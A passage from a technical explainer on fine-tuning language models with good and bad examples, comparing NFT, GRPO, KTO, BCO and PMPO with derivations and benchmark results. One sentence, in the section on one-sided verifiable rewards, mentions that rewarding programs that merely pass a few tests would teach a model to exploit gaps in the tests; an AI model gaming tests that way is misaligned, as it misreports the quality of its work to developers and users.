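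KTO can score far higher on AlpacaEval with a Llama 3 model of the same size. *FocalPO* (2025) reports about 32% to 33% for KTO, compared with 9.3% here. Its training data were different, because the Llama model had written the responses itself and a reward model had judged them, so the gap does not reflect tuning alone. Still, the gap makes RDRO's eight-point lead over KTO on UF-G poor evidence that RDRO is the better method. RDRO's smaller lead over DDRO is more informative, because the two methods share most of their theory and used the same settings.

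## Negative-aware fine-tuning (NFT) and what bad examples add

DDRO and RDRO both depend on the mixture relation, but tests of the two methods used responses that the reference models had not written, so the relation had no reason to hold. In negative-aware fine-tuning (NFT), the model writes its own training responses and a program marks each one correct or incorrect, so the relation holds by construction. Chen and colleagues designed the method for mathematics problems with known answers. This setting is also well suited to measuring what bad examples add, because a developer can discard them, train on the correct answers alone, and compare the results.

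### The training loop

In each round, the current model first answers 512 questions 16 times each. A program checks every final answer, and the fraction that are correct is the estimate of t for that question. The developer drops questions whose estimate is 0 or 1, splits the remaining answers into 16 batches, and updates the model once on each batch. The updated model becomes the reference model for the next round. Chen and colleagues ran 320 rounds, or more than 5,000 updates.

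On a correct answer, NFT is plain supervised fine-tuning. On a wrong answer, it applies supervised fine-tuning to the implied unpreferred distribution, (p_ref − t p_θ)/(1 − t). Dividing both by p_ref, which training cannot change, gives the loss

$$-\log\rho\ \text{ on correct answers},\qquad -\log\frac{1-t\rho}{1-t}\ \text{ on wrong answers}$$

Only p_θ has adjustable parameters, so fitting the implied distribution to the wrong answers changes p_θ itself, and the wrong answers don't require a second model. The developer can save the reference model's probabilities while it generates the answers, so one copy of the model in memory is enough.

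When answers are marked right or wrong, a model that matched p+ exactly after one round would be 100% accurate on these questions, but sixteen small updates move the model only a little way toward p+.

### A classifier inside the language model

Adding a constant to each half of the loss turns it into −log(tρ) for correct answers and −log(1 − tρ) for wrong ones. This is cross-entropy, the usual loss for a classifier, with tρ as the predicted probability that an answer is correct. Before training, ρ is 1, so the prediction is t for every answer, which is the best guess for someone who knows how hard the question is but hasn't read the answer. Training can improve the predictions only by changing how often the model writes each answer.

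Cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the true approval probability a. Since a = t r\*, this happens at ρ = r\*, where the trained model equals the preferred distribution. In the running example, the predictions for A, B and C start at 0.5 and end at 0.8, 0.3 and 0.05.

At t = ½, NFT's loss is −log ρ on correct answers and −log(2 − ρ) on wrong ones, which is DDRO's original loss up to a constant. At other values of t, the two losses have the same minimum but differ because DDRO weights the good and bad sets equally, while NFT weights them by size.

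Chen and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the wrong answers alone are enough to recover p+. This holds in the running example, where every response sometimes gets a bad mark, but fails for a strict checker, which never marks a correct answer wrong. Suppose a model gives two correct answers with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1 and a wrong one with probability 0.5, so that p+ gives the correct answers 0.8 and 0.2. The loss on wrong answers is lowest whenever the wrong answer has probability zero, so a split of 0.2 and 0.8 between the correct answers would do just as well. The proof excludes that split by assuming that no implied unpreferred probability is negative, but the loss cannot enforce this for an answer that never appears among the wrong ones. NFT therefore needs to train on the correct answers to learn their relative probabilities.

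### Tokens, the clip and the weights

The practical version of NFT differs from this loss in three ways. First, it computes a likelihood ratio for each token and adds up the losses. Ratios for whole answers are too sensitive to length, as they are in DDRO, and Chen and colleagues found that they made training numerically unstable.

The token version is only approximate because it uses the question's t for every token. The exact relation would need the chance of success from that point in the solution onward, which may be close to zero after a mistake. Even so, if every possible next token leaves the chance of success unchanged, the expected loss is lowest at ρ = 1, so on average training does not push the model to change there. A single wrong answer still lowers the probability of all its tokens, including the harmless ones.

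NFT also needs protection against the barrier at ρ = 1/t, beyond which the logarithm for wrong answers is undefined. It replaces (1 − tρ)/(1 − t) with a minimum value ε whenever the expression falls below ε, but keeps the expression's own slope. At t = ½ the downward force on a wrong answer's token is then

$$\frac{\rho}{\max(2-\rho,\ \varepsilon)}$$

At ρ = 1.9, the force is 19 when ε is close to zero and 1.9 at the default of ε = 1. Chen and colleagues found that values of ε near zero reduced accuracy, and concluded that training can penalise mistakes too heavily.

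The clip also changes the target when marks are noisy. In the running example, clipping over whole responses gives about (0.86, 0.13, 0.01) instead of (0.80, 0.18, 0.02), a much smaller error than that of DDRO's wrapper, which led to (1, 0, 0). With a strict checker, the clip doesn't change the whole-response target.

The last change gives each question a weight, 1 − t by default. A question the model gets right once in 16 attempts counts 15 times as much as one it gets right 15 times. In tests, this weight and a similar one, √((1 − t)/t), worked better than equal weights.

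### The link to GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used reinforcement learning method for training models to reason. It samples a group of answers to each question and gives every answer an advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. When the scores are 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the average is t and the standard deviation is √(t(1 − t)), so the advantages are

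$$\sqrt{\frac{1-t}{t}}\ \text{ if correct},\qquad -\sqrt{\frac{t}{1-t}}\ \text{ if wrong}$$

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so the advantages sum to zero. GRPO multiplies each token's likelihood ratio by its answer's advantage and adjusts the model to increase the sum of these products.

Chen and colleagues prove that NFT's gradient is identical to GRPO's when the data are fresh, meaning the model has not changed since it wrote the answers, so every ρ is 1. For a question with weight ω, NFT's gradient pushes correct answers up with strength ω and wrong ones down with strength ωt/(1 − t). Setting ω = √((1 − t)/t) turns these pushes into GRPO's advantages. Setting ω = 1 − t gives 1 − t and −t, the advantages in Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division by the standard deviation.

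They take this as partial justification for GRPO's normalisation, which its inventors had introduced as an empirical technique. The justification holds for the balance between the upward and downward pushes, which follows from the mixture relation, but not for the division by the standard deviation, which enters only through the choice of ω.

The proof also covers only the first of the 16 updates in each round. After that, the model differs from the one that generated the answers, so a token's probability under the two models can differ by a ratio ρ (current over original). For a token in a correct answer, GRPO stops raising the probability once ρ passes a fixed limit, 1.28 in these experiments, whereas NFT keeps raising it with a weight that shrinks as 1/ρ.

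### Results on mathematics problems

Chen and colleagues trained two Qwen models on about 17,000 questions and averaged their accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. DAPO is a strong variant of GRPO that, like NFT, discards questions whose answers are all right or all wrong.

| Training | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 29.6 |
| Correct answers only | 48.3 | 52.8 |
| GRPO | 49.5 | – |
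| Dr. GRPO | 49.8 | – |
| DAPO | 51.2 | 59.9 |
| NFT | 51.7 | 59.2 |

NFT and DAPO perform about equally well. Comparing NFT with training on correct answers only is more interesting, because both methods have the same target, p+. Training on correct answers only achieves about 80% of NFT's total gain at 32B and slightly more at 7B. Including wrong answers adds 3.4 points at 7B and 6.4 points at 32B.

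Chen and colleagues suggest that wrong answers matter more for larger models. The evidence is thin, because the smaller model had extra training in mathematics and the larger one was allowed longer answers. The benefit of including wrong answers also varied between tests. With the 7B model, training on correct answers alone was slightly better on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students (33.7% against 32.0%), but much worse on the easier AMC (79.7% against 88.5%).

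The two methods also weighted questions differently. NFT used 1 − t, while training on correct answers used equal weights. Equal weights did worse when Chen and colleagues compared weighting schemes, so part of the gap may come from the weights. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), a preregistered comparison of GRPO with training on correct answers, raises the possibility that GRPO's edge is mostly "an expensive data-selection mechanism", because GRPO gets no training signal from questions that the model always or never gets right. That explanation does not apply to the NFT experiments, where both methods discarded those questions.

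The models also differed in entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. At both model sizes, entropy tended to fall during training on correct answers only and to rise under NFT and DAPO. Chen and colleagues think the extra exploration that comes with higher entropy may explain NFT's higher scores. Since the methods share a target, the difference must come from how they approach it.

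### The same direction with less noise

When a model's data are fresh, there is a strict limit on what wrong answers can add. A model's probabilities sum to one, so the gradient of log p_θ, averaged over the model's own answers, is zero. Splitting that average into correct and wrong answers gives

$$t\,E_+[\nabla\log p_\theta]=-(1-t)\,E_-[\nabla\log p_\theta]$$

Raising the probability of correct answers therefore has the same average effect as lowering the probability of wrong ones. The mismatch in weights also disappears at this point, so NFT with weight 1 − t and training on correct answers with equal weights make the same first update on average, apart from small sampling corrections.

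But bad responses can make that update less noisy. In the running example, if we use only good responses, one random response pushes the score that determines A's probability by 0.15 on average, with a variance of 0.1025. If we use both kinds, weighting good responses by 1 − t and bad ones by −t, the average is still 0.15 but the variance falls to 0.04. A developer who discards the bad responses would therefore need about 2.6 times as many samples to estimate the average push equally accurately.

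This factor is roughly 1/(1 − t) when the noise is much larger than the average push, as it usually is. Wrong answers are therefore most valuable on questions where they are rare. The factor is 10 for questions the model gets right 90% of the time, but only 1.1 for those it gets right 10% of the time.

### Training on one kind of answer

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a 7B Qwen model on only its correct answers and another on only its wrong ones. They measured the percentage of questions for which at least one of k attempts was correct.

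| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

A model trained only on wrong answers nearly matches GRPO on the first attempt and, given many attempts, can still solve the range of problems the original model could. Training only on correct answers loses part of that range. The AIME results at 256 attempts per question (k = 256) are less informative, because the test has 30 questions and the ten-point gap between the two methods is a difference of three questions.

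Given the equation above, we should expect training on wrong answers to work, although the paper's title calls the result surprising. One objective in the paper is to raise the total probability of correct answers, and the other is to lower the total probability of wrong ones. These totals sum to one, so the two objectives are the same, and the difference between the trained models still needs an explanation.

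The most likely reason is that training uses only eight answers per question. If a question has two equally good solutions and the sample contains only one, training on correct answers makes that one more probable at the expense of the other. It is then more likely to appear in the next sample, so chance differences can build up. Penalising wrong answers doesn't have this problem, because a penalised answer becomes rarer. Zhu and colleagues point out that these updates also stop once the model stops making mistakes. They got the best overall results by training on both kinds of answer but giving correct ones a tenth of their usual weight.

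Studies of other tasks have found similar results. *EAPO* (2026) finds that entropy drops quickly when a model learns to answer open-ended questions from only good samples, and stays higher when it learns from bad ones. In *Aletheia* (2026), which trains models to judge code, a method that used bad examples beat one that used only good ones at every model size, even though the first method's data were less fresh.

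Bad examples alone don't determine where the probability taken from them should go. In the gradient analysis by Zhu and colleagues, a penalty on one token raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities. For example, if three possible next tokens, A, B and C, have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model wrongly picks C, one large update might change the probabilities to 0.625, 0.307 and 0.068. Nearly all the probability taken from C goes to A, which was already the most likely token. This helps if the most likely token is right, as it often is for a Qwen model on school mathematics, but it does little for a good answer that the model rarely produces.

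*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) acknowledges this limitation but argues for learning from bad examples alone when a checker can reliably reject wrong answers but cannot confirm that an answer is correct. For example, a program that fails a test is definitely wrong, but one that passes a few tests may still contain a bug, so rewarding every program that passes would teach the model to exploit gaps in the tests.

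### When someone else wrote the answers

These guarantees don't apply to a fixed dataset written by other models, because the average gradient over its responses may not be zero. Good and bad examples can then push the model in different directions.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, tested how good and bad examples contribute to the responses a model gives at the end of training. They collected the final model's responses to new prompts, then measured whether each kind of example was moving the model toward them at earlier stages of training. In DPO on a fixed dataset, good examples contributed most of this movement for prompts like those in the training data. For prompts from a different dataset, good examples moved the model toward its final responses early in training while bad examples worked against this movement,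 and later the roles reversed. Removing either kind while it was working against the movement made the final model worse, so the opposition seems to have been useful.

In online training with GRPO and the older, related method PPO, good examples consistently pushed the model toward its final responses and bad examples pushed it away, so the two effects almost cancelled out. Wang and colleagues interpret this as bad examples sustaining exploration. If the data were strictly fresh and responses were marked only right or wrong, the two effects should agree on average. The opposition they found must therefore come from differences from those conditions, such as the graded scores in their PPO experiments, or from the limits on the size of updates. It would be a mistake to apply conclusions about bad examples from one kind of training to the other.

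Other studies with fixed data show that the effect of bad examples depends heavily on what they contain. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, fine-tuned a 14B model to imitate 19,000 long solutions that all ended in a wrong answer. It scored 41.7% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 10.0% for the standard instruction-following version of the same model and 52.8% after training on correct solutions to the same questions. Long wrong solutions evidently contain many good steps, which NFT and GRPO make less likely along with the mistakes.

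Yang and colleagues also started from a model already trained on long solutions. Further training on correct answers lowered its AIME score by 7.5 points, while every method that also used wrong answers did better. Wrong answers made up less than a quarter of that dataset, and by the noise argument they should help most at roughly that proportion, although the argument strictly applies only to fresh data.

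The largest gains come from multiple-choice tests. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) trained one copy of a model on correct answers to science questions and another on wrong answers, then chose the option with the highest ratio of the first copy's probability to the second's. This ratio estimates p+/p-, the inverse of DDRO's density ratio. Accuracy rose from 60% to 81%, compared with 66% for the copy trained on correct answers alone. Doubling the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 points, while doubling the number of correct answers added less than one.

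I doubt the model learned much science from those 64 mistakes. Wrong answers from an unrelated dataset still raised accuracy to 70%, which suggests part of the gain comes from dividing out how probable a phrase is in general. But plausible wrong answers helped more than irrelevant ones, and *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about wrong answers with plausible reasoning. Another limitation is that the method can't easily generate text.

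### The case for correct answers only

Xu and Fang (2026), in *Improving Reasoning Ability via Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation under Positive Rollouts*, argue that a developer can train a model without wrong answers. They reason that there are so many ways to fail at a hard problem that penalising a handful covers almost none of them, and that the label "wrong" doesn't distinguish a near miss from nonsense. They add that raising the probability of correct answers lowers that of wrong ones anyway, since probabilities sum to one. This is correct, but raising the probability of the sampled correct answers also lowers that of correct answers missing from the sample.

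Xu and Fang's method, POPO, averaged 63.1% on five mathematics benchmarks with the 7B Qwen model, compared with 61.2% for GRPO and 62.2% for DAPO. A question counted as solved if any of eight attempts was correct. On AIME 2025, POPO scored 36.7% and GRPO 30.0%, a difference of two questions. With a 7B model that had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, POPO had almost no advantage over the best GRPO variant. Xu and Fang suggest that wrong answers may be more informative for such a model.

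Besides discarding wrong answers, POPO gives extra weight to correct answers that are already probable, rewards entropy, and keeps the model's internal representations close to those of a slowly updated copy. On AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, a 1.5B model averaged 37.3% with POPO and 33.3% with GRPO. POPO's average fell to 30.9% without the slow updating and to 32.9% without the extra weights, so training on correct answers alone beat GRPO only with both of these components. In another test, adding wrong answers hurt performance, but the test rewarded those answers instead of penalising them, so it doesn't show whether they are useful as bad examples.

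### Image generators

Zheng and colleagues extended NFT to diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image in many small steps. At each step the model predicts a velocity, the direction in which to change the image. The probability of a finished image is hard to compute, so there is no likelihood ratio to put into the loss. DiffusionNFT instead uses the fact that the velocities of the preferred, original and unpreferred distributions lie on a straight line. It fits one velocity to the good images and its mirror image, reflected through the original model's velocity, to the bad ones:

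$$v_\pm=v_{\text{ref}}\pm\beta\,(v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}})$$

Training raised a model's score on GenEval, which tests whether images match detailed descriptions, from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 steps. FlowGRPO, a version of GRPO for image models, needed more than 5,000 steps to reach 0.95. The starting score of 0.24 exaggerates the improvement because it was measured without guidance, a standard technique that raises the same model's score to 0.63.

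When Zheng and colleagues removed the bad images from the loss, the scores collapsed almost immediately, whereas language models improve a great deal from correct answers alone. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) explained the difference in *DiffusionART*. In theory, good and bad images both push the velocity in the same direction, so either set should be enough. In practice, the velocity the model uses to generate images differs from the one that would exactly describe those images. Training on good images pulls the model toward the second velocity, and training on bad images pushes it away. Neither movement improves the images, and the two cancel fully only where good and bad images carry equal weight.

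Training on both good and bad images still collapsed when the reference model was always the latest version of the trained model. A reference model that lags behind prevents this. To find out why, Wan and colleagues removed the lagging model from the loss but still used it to generate images, which did not help. The stability came from the loss pulling the trained model back toward its older version, and this pull disappears when the two are identical.

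## KTO, BCO and PMPO: using the same data without estimating the preferred distribution

NFT, DDRO and RDRO all aim to learn the preferred distribution, p+. KTO, BCO and PMPO, all from 2024, train on the same kind of marked responses but do not need the mixture relation or a value for t, the approval share. KTO starts from a psychological theory of gains and losses, and BCO from a classifier. PMPO starts from p+ itself, but its usual settings lead to a different distribution. Each loss still has a distribution that minimizes it, and the example with responses A, B and C shows how far these distributions are from p+ = (0.80, 0.18, 0.02).

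### KTO and prospect theory

KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimization. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory to explain how people choose between gambles. In their 1992 version, people judge an outcome z by how far it lies above or below a reference point z₀:

$$v(z)=\begin{cases}(z-z_0)^{0.88} & \text{for gains}\\ -2.25\,(z_0-z)^{0.88} & \text{for losses}\end{cases}$$

The exponent makes each extra dollar count a little less than the one before. The factor 2.25 expresses loss aversion by making a $100 loss weigh 2.25 times as much as a $100 gain.

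Ethayarajh and colleagues apply this idea to a response's log-likelihood ratio, log ρ. They replace the power function, which makes training numerically unstable, with the logistic function σ. The value of a response is then

$$v=\begin{cases}\lambda_+\,\sigma\big(\beta(\log\rho-z_0)\big) & \text{if marked good}\\ \lambda_-\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-\log\rho)\big) & \text{if marked bad}\end{cases}$$

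and the loss is the average of λ − v over all the examples, where λ is λ₊ or λ₋ according to the mark. A good example has a high value if training has made it more probable, and a bad example if training has made it less probable.

The constant β sets how quickly the value levels off, and λ₊ and λ₋ weight the good and bad examples. The reference point z₀ is KL(p_θ‖p_ref), which equals the average log ρ of the trained model's own responses. A good response therefore counts as a gain only if its probability has risen by more than is typical for those responses.

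Sampling new responses to compute z₀ would be slow, so KTO estimates it by matching each prompt in a batch with the response to a different prompt, averaging log ρ over these mismatched pairs, and replacing a negative average with zero. It treats this estimate as a constant when computing the gradient. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is biased, but compare it to people's habit of judging by examples they have seen recently.

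In practice, KTO keeps little of the psychology behind it except a reference point and a loss that levels off at both ends. Both weights are 1 by default, which removes loss aversion. The recommended settings give good examples up to one and a half times the total weight of bad ones, which reverses loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that people almost certainly don't judge text the way they judge monetary gambles.

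### Why KTO's ideal solution is all-or-nothing

Suppose the data contain N good and M bad examples. Response y then appears about N·p+(y) times among the good examples and M·p-(y) times among the bad ones. Since σ(−u) = 1 − σ(u), its contributions to the total loss combine into a single term plus a constant:

$$-\big(\lambda_+N\,p^+(y)-\lambda_-M\,p^-(y)\big)\,\sigma\big(\beta(\log\rho(y)-z_0)\big)$$

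σ increases with ρ, so whether a higher or lower probability reduces the loss depends only on the sign of the bracket. For 1,000 marked responses in the running example, with both weights at 1, the bracket is 400 − 100 = 300 for A, 90 − 210 = −120 for B, and 10 − 190 = −180 for C. The loss falls as A becomes more probable and as B or C becomes less probable, so the ideal solution is (1, 0, 0), where the model always answers A.

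The value of z₀ changes the size of each push but never its direction. The conclusion therefore holds even though z₀ moves during training.

In terms of the density ratio g\* = p-/p+, KTO raises a response's probability only if

$$g^*(y)<\frac{\lambda_+N}{\lambda_-M}$$

The weights thus set a cut-off. With a balanced dataset and equal weights, the cut-off is 1, so A passes at 0.25 and the others fail at 2.33 and 19. If the developer discarded 90% of the good examples and kept the same weights, the cut-off would drop to 0.1 and the loss would push down even A's probability. In a real model, the freed probability would go largely to responses that nobody has marked. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights that keep the right-hand side between 1 and 1.5. Discarding examples at random does not change g\*, so weights chosen this way restore a sensible cut-off.

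If several responses pass, they share the probability. At a typical β of 0.1, each one's share is nearly proportional to its bracket. If a reference model gives two responses equally often and their approval probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, KTO with equal weights would split the probability about 80 to 20, whereas p+ splits it 60 to 40. But when a program marks answers right or wrong, every correct answer's bracket is proportional to its probability under the reference model, so KTO's ideal solution is p+ for any β up to 1.

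Ethayarajh and colleagues prove the all-or-nothing result for a case with two responses, where a fraction q > 1/2 of the comparisons favour one response and the rest favour the other. If the developer splits the pairs into single examples and weights them equally, the best KTO model always gives the majority's choice. The best DPO model multiplies the reference model's odds by (q/(1 − q))^{1/β}. With q = 0.6 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 58, so if the reference model favours the minority's choice by more than 58 to 1, the best DPO model still gives that choice the higher probability.

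Ethayarajh and colleagues count this as a better worst case for KTO, which is right if the minority's marks are mistakes. But if people really disagree, KTO follows the majority's preference entirely, however narrow the majority. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that this conflicts with many theories of fairness.

### The early KTO experiments

KTO grew out of an unexpected result. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Pythia and Llama models with a simplified form of reinforcement learning that gave the preferred response in each pair a reward of +1 and the other −1. This method matched DPO for every model except the largest, which had 30 billion parameters. The result suggested that good/bad labels might contain most of the useful information.

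They then compared KTO with DPO on the same models and data, using GPT-4 to judge the responses against those in the dataset. After supervised fine-tuning, the two methods performed about equally well at all model sizes. Without this step, KTO beat DPO on the three Llama models, significantly on two. Without it, DPO also produced long, rambling responses that invented further turns of the conversation, while KTO left the average length about the same.

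Another experiment used UltraFeedback to train Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. The scores are percentages of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and on the reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard.

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
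| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO with z₀ = 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with log σ in place of σ | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with no levelling off | 42.0 | 6.1 |

Every GSM8K score is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests a test of 200 questions and a standard error of about 3.5 points. KTO's lead over DPO is too large to be chance, but the four points that z₀ adds might be. The score in the last row collapses because, without the levelling off, a bad example adds +log ρ to the loss, so the loss has no minimum.

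Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether KTO needed data from pairs by discarding 90% of the good examples and raising λ₊ to 13.33. A Llama 7B model trained on the rest still outperformed DPO on the full dataset. In a separate test with Mistral 7B, they kept one response per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. That model beat the dataset's own responses 63% of the time, compared with 65% for KTO on all the data and 60% for DPO.

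Human judges saw a larger difference. In 214 comparisons for each method, they preferred the KTO model's response to the dataset's 73% of the time and the DPO model's 62% of the time. These results are strong evidence that a developer can do without pairs, but weaker evidence that KTO is the better method when pairs are available, because all the methods used DPO's default learning rate and optimiser, which may not suit KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues later recommended a learning rate ten times higher for KTO.

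### BCO: a classifier with an offset

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, approached the problem without any psychology. They train the language model as a classifier that predicts whether a response has a good mark. The predicted probability is σ(β log ρ − δ), where δ is an offset, and the loss is the usual one for classifiers:

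$$E_+\big[-\log\sigma(\beta\log\rho-\delta)\big]+E_-\big[-\log\sigma(\delta-\beta\log\rho)\big]$$

NFT and BCO both treat the language model as a classifier. NFT predicts the probability of approval as tρ, while BCO predicts its logit (log-odds) as β log ρ − δ.

To justify the loss, Jung and colleagues show that it is always larger than DPO's. For any numbers u and v,

$$\sigma(u)\,\sigma(v)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}+e^{-v}+e^{-u-v}}<\frac{1}{1+e^{-u-v}}=\sigma(u+v)$$

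Taking negative logarithms gives −log σ(u + v) < −log σ(u) − log σ(v). Let u be the logit of a good response and v the negative of the logit of a bad one. Their sum is β log ρ for the good response minus β log ρ for the bad one, because the offsets cancel. The left side is therefore DPO's loss on the pair, and the right side is BCO's loss on the two separate examples, so minimising BCO's loss minimises an upper bound on DPO's.

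The gap between the two losses depends on e^{−u} + e^{−v}, which is smallest when δ is halfway between the good response's β log ρ and the bad response's. BCO therefore sets δ to the midpoint between the average β log ρ of the good examples and the average of the bad examples, and uses a moving average to keep it steady.

On its own, an upper bound guarantees little, because one loss can lie above another everywhere and have its minimum in a different place. Here the minima do agree in an important case. Suppose someone makes pairs by drawing a good response from p+ and a bad response to the same prompt from p-. If a pair contains y₁ and y₂, the odds that y₁ is the good one are p+(y₁)/p-(y₁) divided by p+(y₂)/p-(y₂). This is the Bradley-Terry formula with log(p+/p-) as the score, so DPO would converge to

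$$p_\theta(y|x)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{p^+(y|x)}{p^-(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

BCO leads to the same distribution if δ is free to take any value. The best classifier for equally weighted sets of good and bad examples has the logit log(p+/p-). Setting β log ρ − δ equal to this and solving for p_θ gives the formula above, where δ provides the factor that makes the probabilities sum to one.

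At β = 1, the products of p_ref and p+/p- are 2 for A, 0.129 for B and 0.011 for C. They add up to 2.14, so without an offset no language model could match the best classifier. Dividing by the total gives about (0.935, 0.060, 0.005). BCO's midpoint rule for δ changes this slightly to about (0.95, 0.05, 0.004). At β = 0.1, the value Jung and colleagues used in early experiments, the exponent on p+/p- is 10 and the model almost always answers A.

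The same distribution also solves reward maximisation with a KL penalty when the reward is the log odds of approval, log(a/(1 − a)). For p+, the reward was log a. The two rewards are nearly equal for responses that the labeller usually rejects, but only the log odds grow without limit as a approaches 1. This makes BCO badly behaved when the labeller is a program that marks answers right or wrong. The classifier can then become perfect if the model gives wrong answers zero probability, however it divides its probability among the correct ones.

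### Which examples each loss ignores

On each example, KTO and BCO change the response's log-probability in the same direction, but their gradients differ in size. Let s be β(log ρ − reference point) for KTO and the logit for BCO. For a good example, the gradient with respect to the log-probability has size βσ(−s) under BCO and βσ(s)σ(−s) under KTO with λ₊ = 1. If the model has made a good response much less probable, with s = −5, these sizes are 0.993β and 0.007β. The example therefore has almost no effect on the KTO update, while its BCO gradient is close to its maximum of β.

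Ethayarajh and colleagues think KTO's behaviour protects against wrong labels, because if training keeps making a response marked good less likely, the mark may be wrong. They acknowledge that KTO may also ignore hard but important examples. Jung and colleagues recommend BCO to anyone who wants to treat all examples equally. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026), which uses marks to fit models to individual users, attributes BCO's stability partly to the preserved gradients.

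How much this matters depends on β. At β = 0.1, KTO's force on a response falls to half its maximum only when log ρ is about 18 away from z₀, a change in probability by a factor of roughly 45 million. Long responses can reach this point, since a 200-token response needs an average change of only about 9% per token.

Jung and colleagues also object to KTO's rule that z₀ cannot be negative. On data that the reference model wrote, the average log ρ is −KL(p_ref‖p_θ), so it must fall below zero as the model learns. They argue that keeping the reference point at zero holds the model too close to where it started. Since z₀ cannot change the direction in which KTO pushes a response, their objection concerns the speed of learning and the balance between examples, not the ideal solution.

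### BCO's experiments

Jung and colleagues trained four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o as the judge. On two paired datasets, UltraFeedback and Capybara, BCO performed about as well as DPO in most cases. KTO and BCO with δ fixed at zero both improved on supervised fine-tuning but usually did worse than DPO, so the offset δ seems to matter. In an earlier experiment with a 1.6-billion-parameter model, adding the offset raised the win rate against GPT-3.5 from 12.2% to 13.8%, and also correcting for differences between the prompts in the good and bad sets raised it to 16.2%.

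Jung and colleagues also compared the methods on HelpSteer2, whose responses have helpfulness scores on a five-level scale. For BCO and KTO, they counted only the top score as good. For DPO, they paired the two responses to each prompt and marked the higher-scoring one as the winner, leaving out ties. BCO beat DPO on all four models, but KTO did so only on the small ones.

A likely reason is that the scores measure absolute quality, which the pairs discard. If two responses score 2 and 1, DPO raises the first relative to the second, while BCO treats both as bad. If they score 4 and 3, both methods treat only the first as good. The advantage thus depends on a sensible threshold, and using HelpSteer2's top score as the threshold is strict.

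These findings conflict with the KTO ablation, in which replacing σ with log σ (the function BCO uses) lowered reasoning scores by about ten points. The two studies used different models, tests and reference points, so neither shows conclusively which function is better.

### PMPO: maximising the chance of success

*Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, 2024) treats approval as a random event that the model should make more likely. Its method, PMPO (preference-based maximum a posteriori policy optimisation), extends an earlier method for training robots. PMPO uses expectation-maximisation, a standard technique that alternates between two easier problems instead of solving one hard one.

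The quantity to maximise is the logarithm of the model's approval rate. For any distribution q over responses, we can split it into two terms:

$$\log E_{p_\theta}[a]=E_q\!\left[\log\frac{p_\theta\,a}{q}\right]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x,\text{good})\big)$$

The KL term is never negative, so the other term is a lower bound on the log approval rate. The expectation step holds the model at the reference model and makes the KL term zero by setting q to p+, the distribution of the reference model's responses given approval. The maximisation step holds q at p+ and changes the model to raise the lower bound. Only log p_θ depends on the model, so this step maximises the average of log p_θ over the good pile, which is supervised fine-tuning.

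One round of expectation-maximisation therefore has the same target as NFT or RDRO. Further rounds lead to p_ref·aⁿ, just as repeated exact matching does. The derivation does not use bad responses, and adding them is the main contribution of Abdolmaleki and colleagues.

### Why bad examples alone need a KL term

They rewrite the same objective in terms of the bad pile. Since p+ = (p_ref − (1 − t)p-)/t, an average over p+ is a difference between averages over p_ref and p-. Multiplying by t/(1 − t) to simplify the weights gives

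$$\frac{t}{1-t}E_+[\log p_\theta]=-E_-[\log p_\theta]-\frac{1}{1-t}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,p_\theta)+\text{constant}$$

Maximizing the right side makes bad responses less probable while keeping the model close to the reference model. The KL term comes out of the algebra and is necessary, because without it the objective could grow without limit as the probability of any bad response went to zero.

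PMPO replaces the exact weight 1/(1 − t) with a constant, written here as κ, so the developer does not need to know t. In the running example, t is 0.5, so the exact weight is 2. For a given κ, the best model is proportional to κp_ref − p-, provided this is positive for every response. With κ = 2, the best model is (0.80, 0.18, 0.02), which is p+. With κ = 3, it is (0.65, 0.24, 0.11), which is closer to the reference model. With κ = 1.5, κp_ref − p- is −0.08 for C, so the penalty is too weak and the objective rises without limit as the probability of C approaches zero.

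The exact weight is always greater than 1, and it grows with the approval share. If most responses are good, the few bad ones should change the model only a little.

The full PMPO objective combines the two piles, with weight w on the good one:

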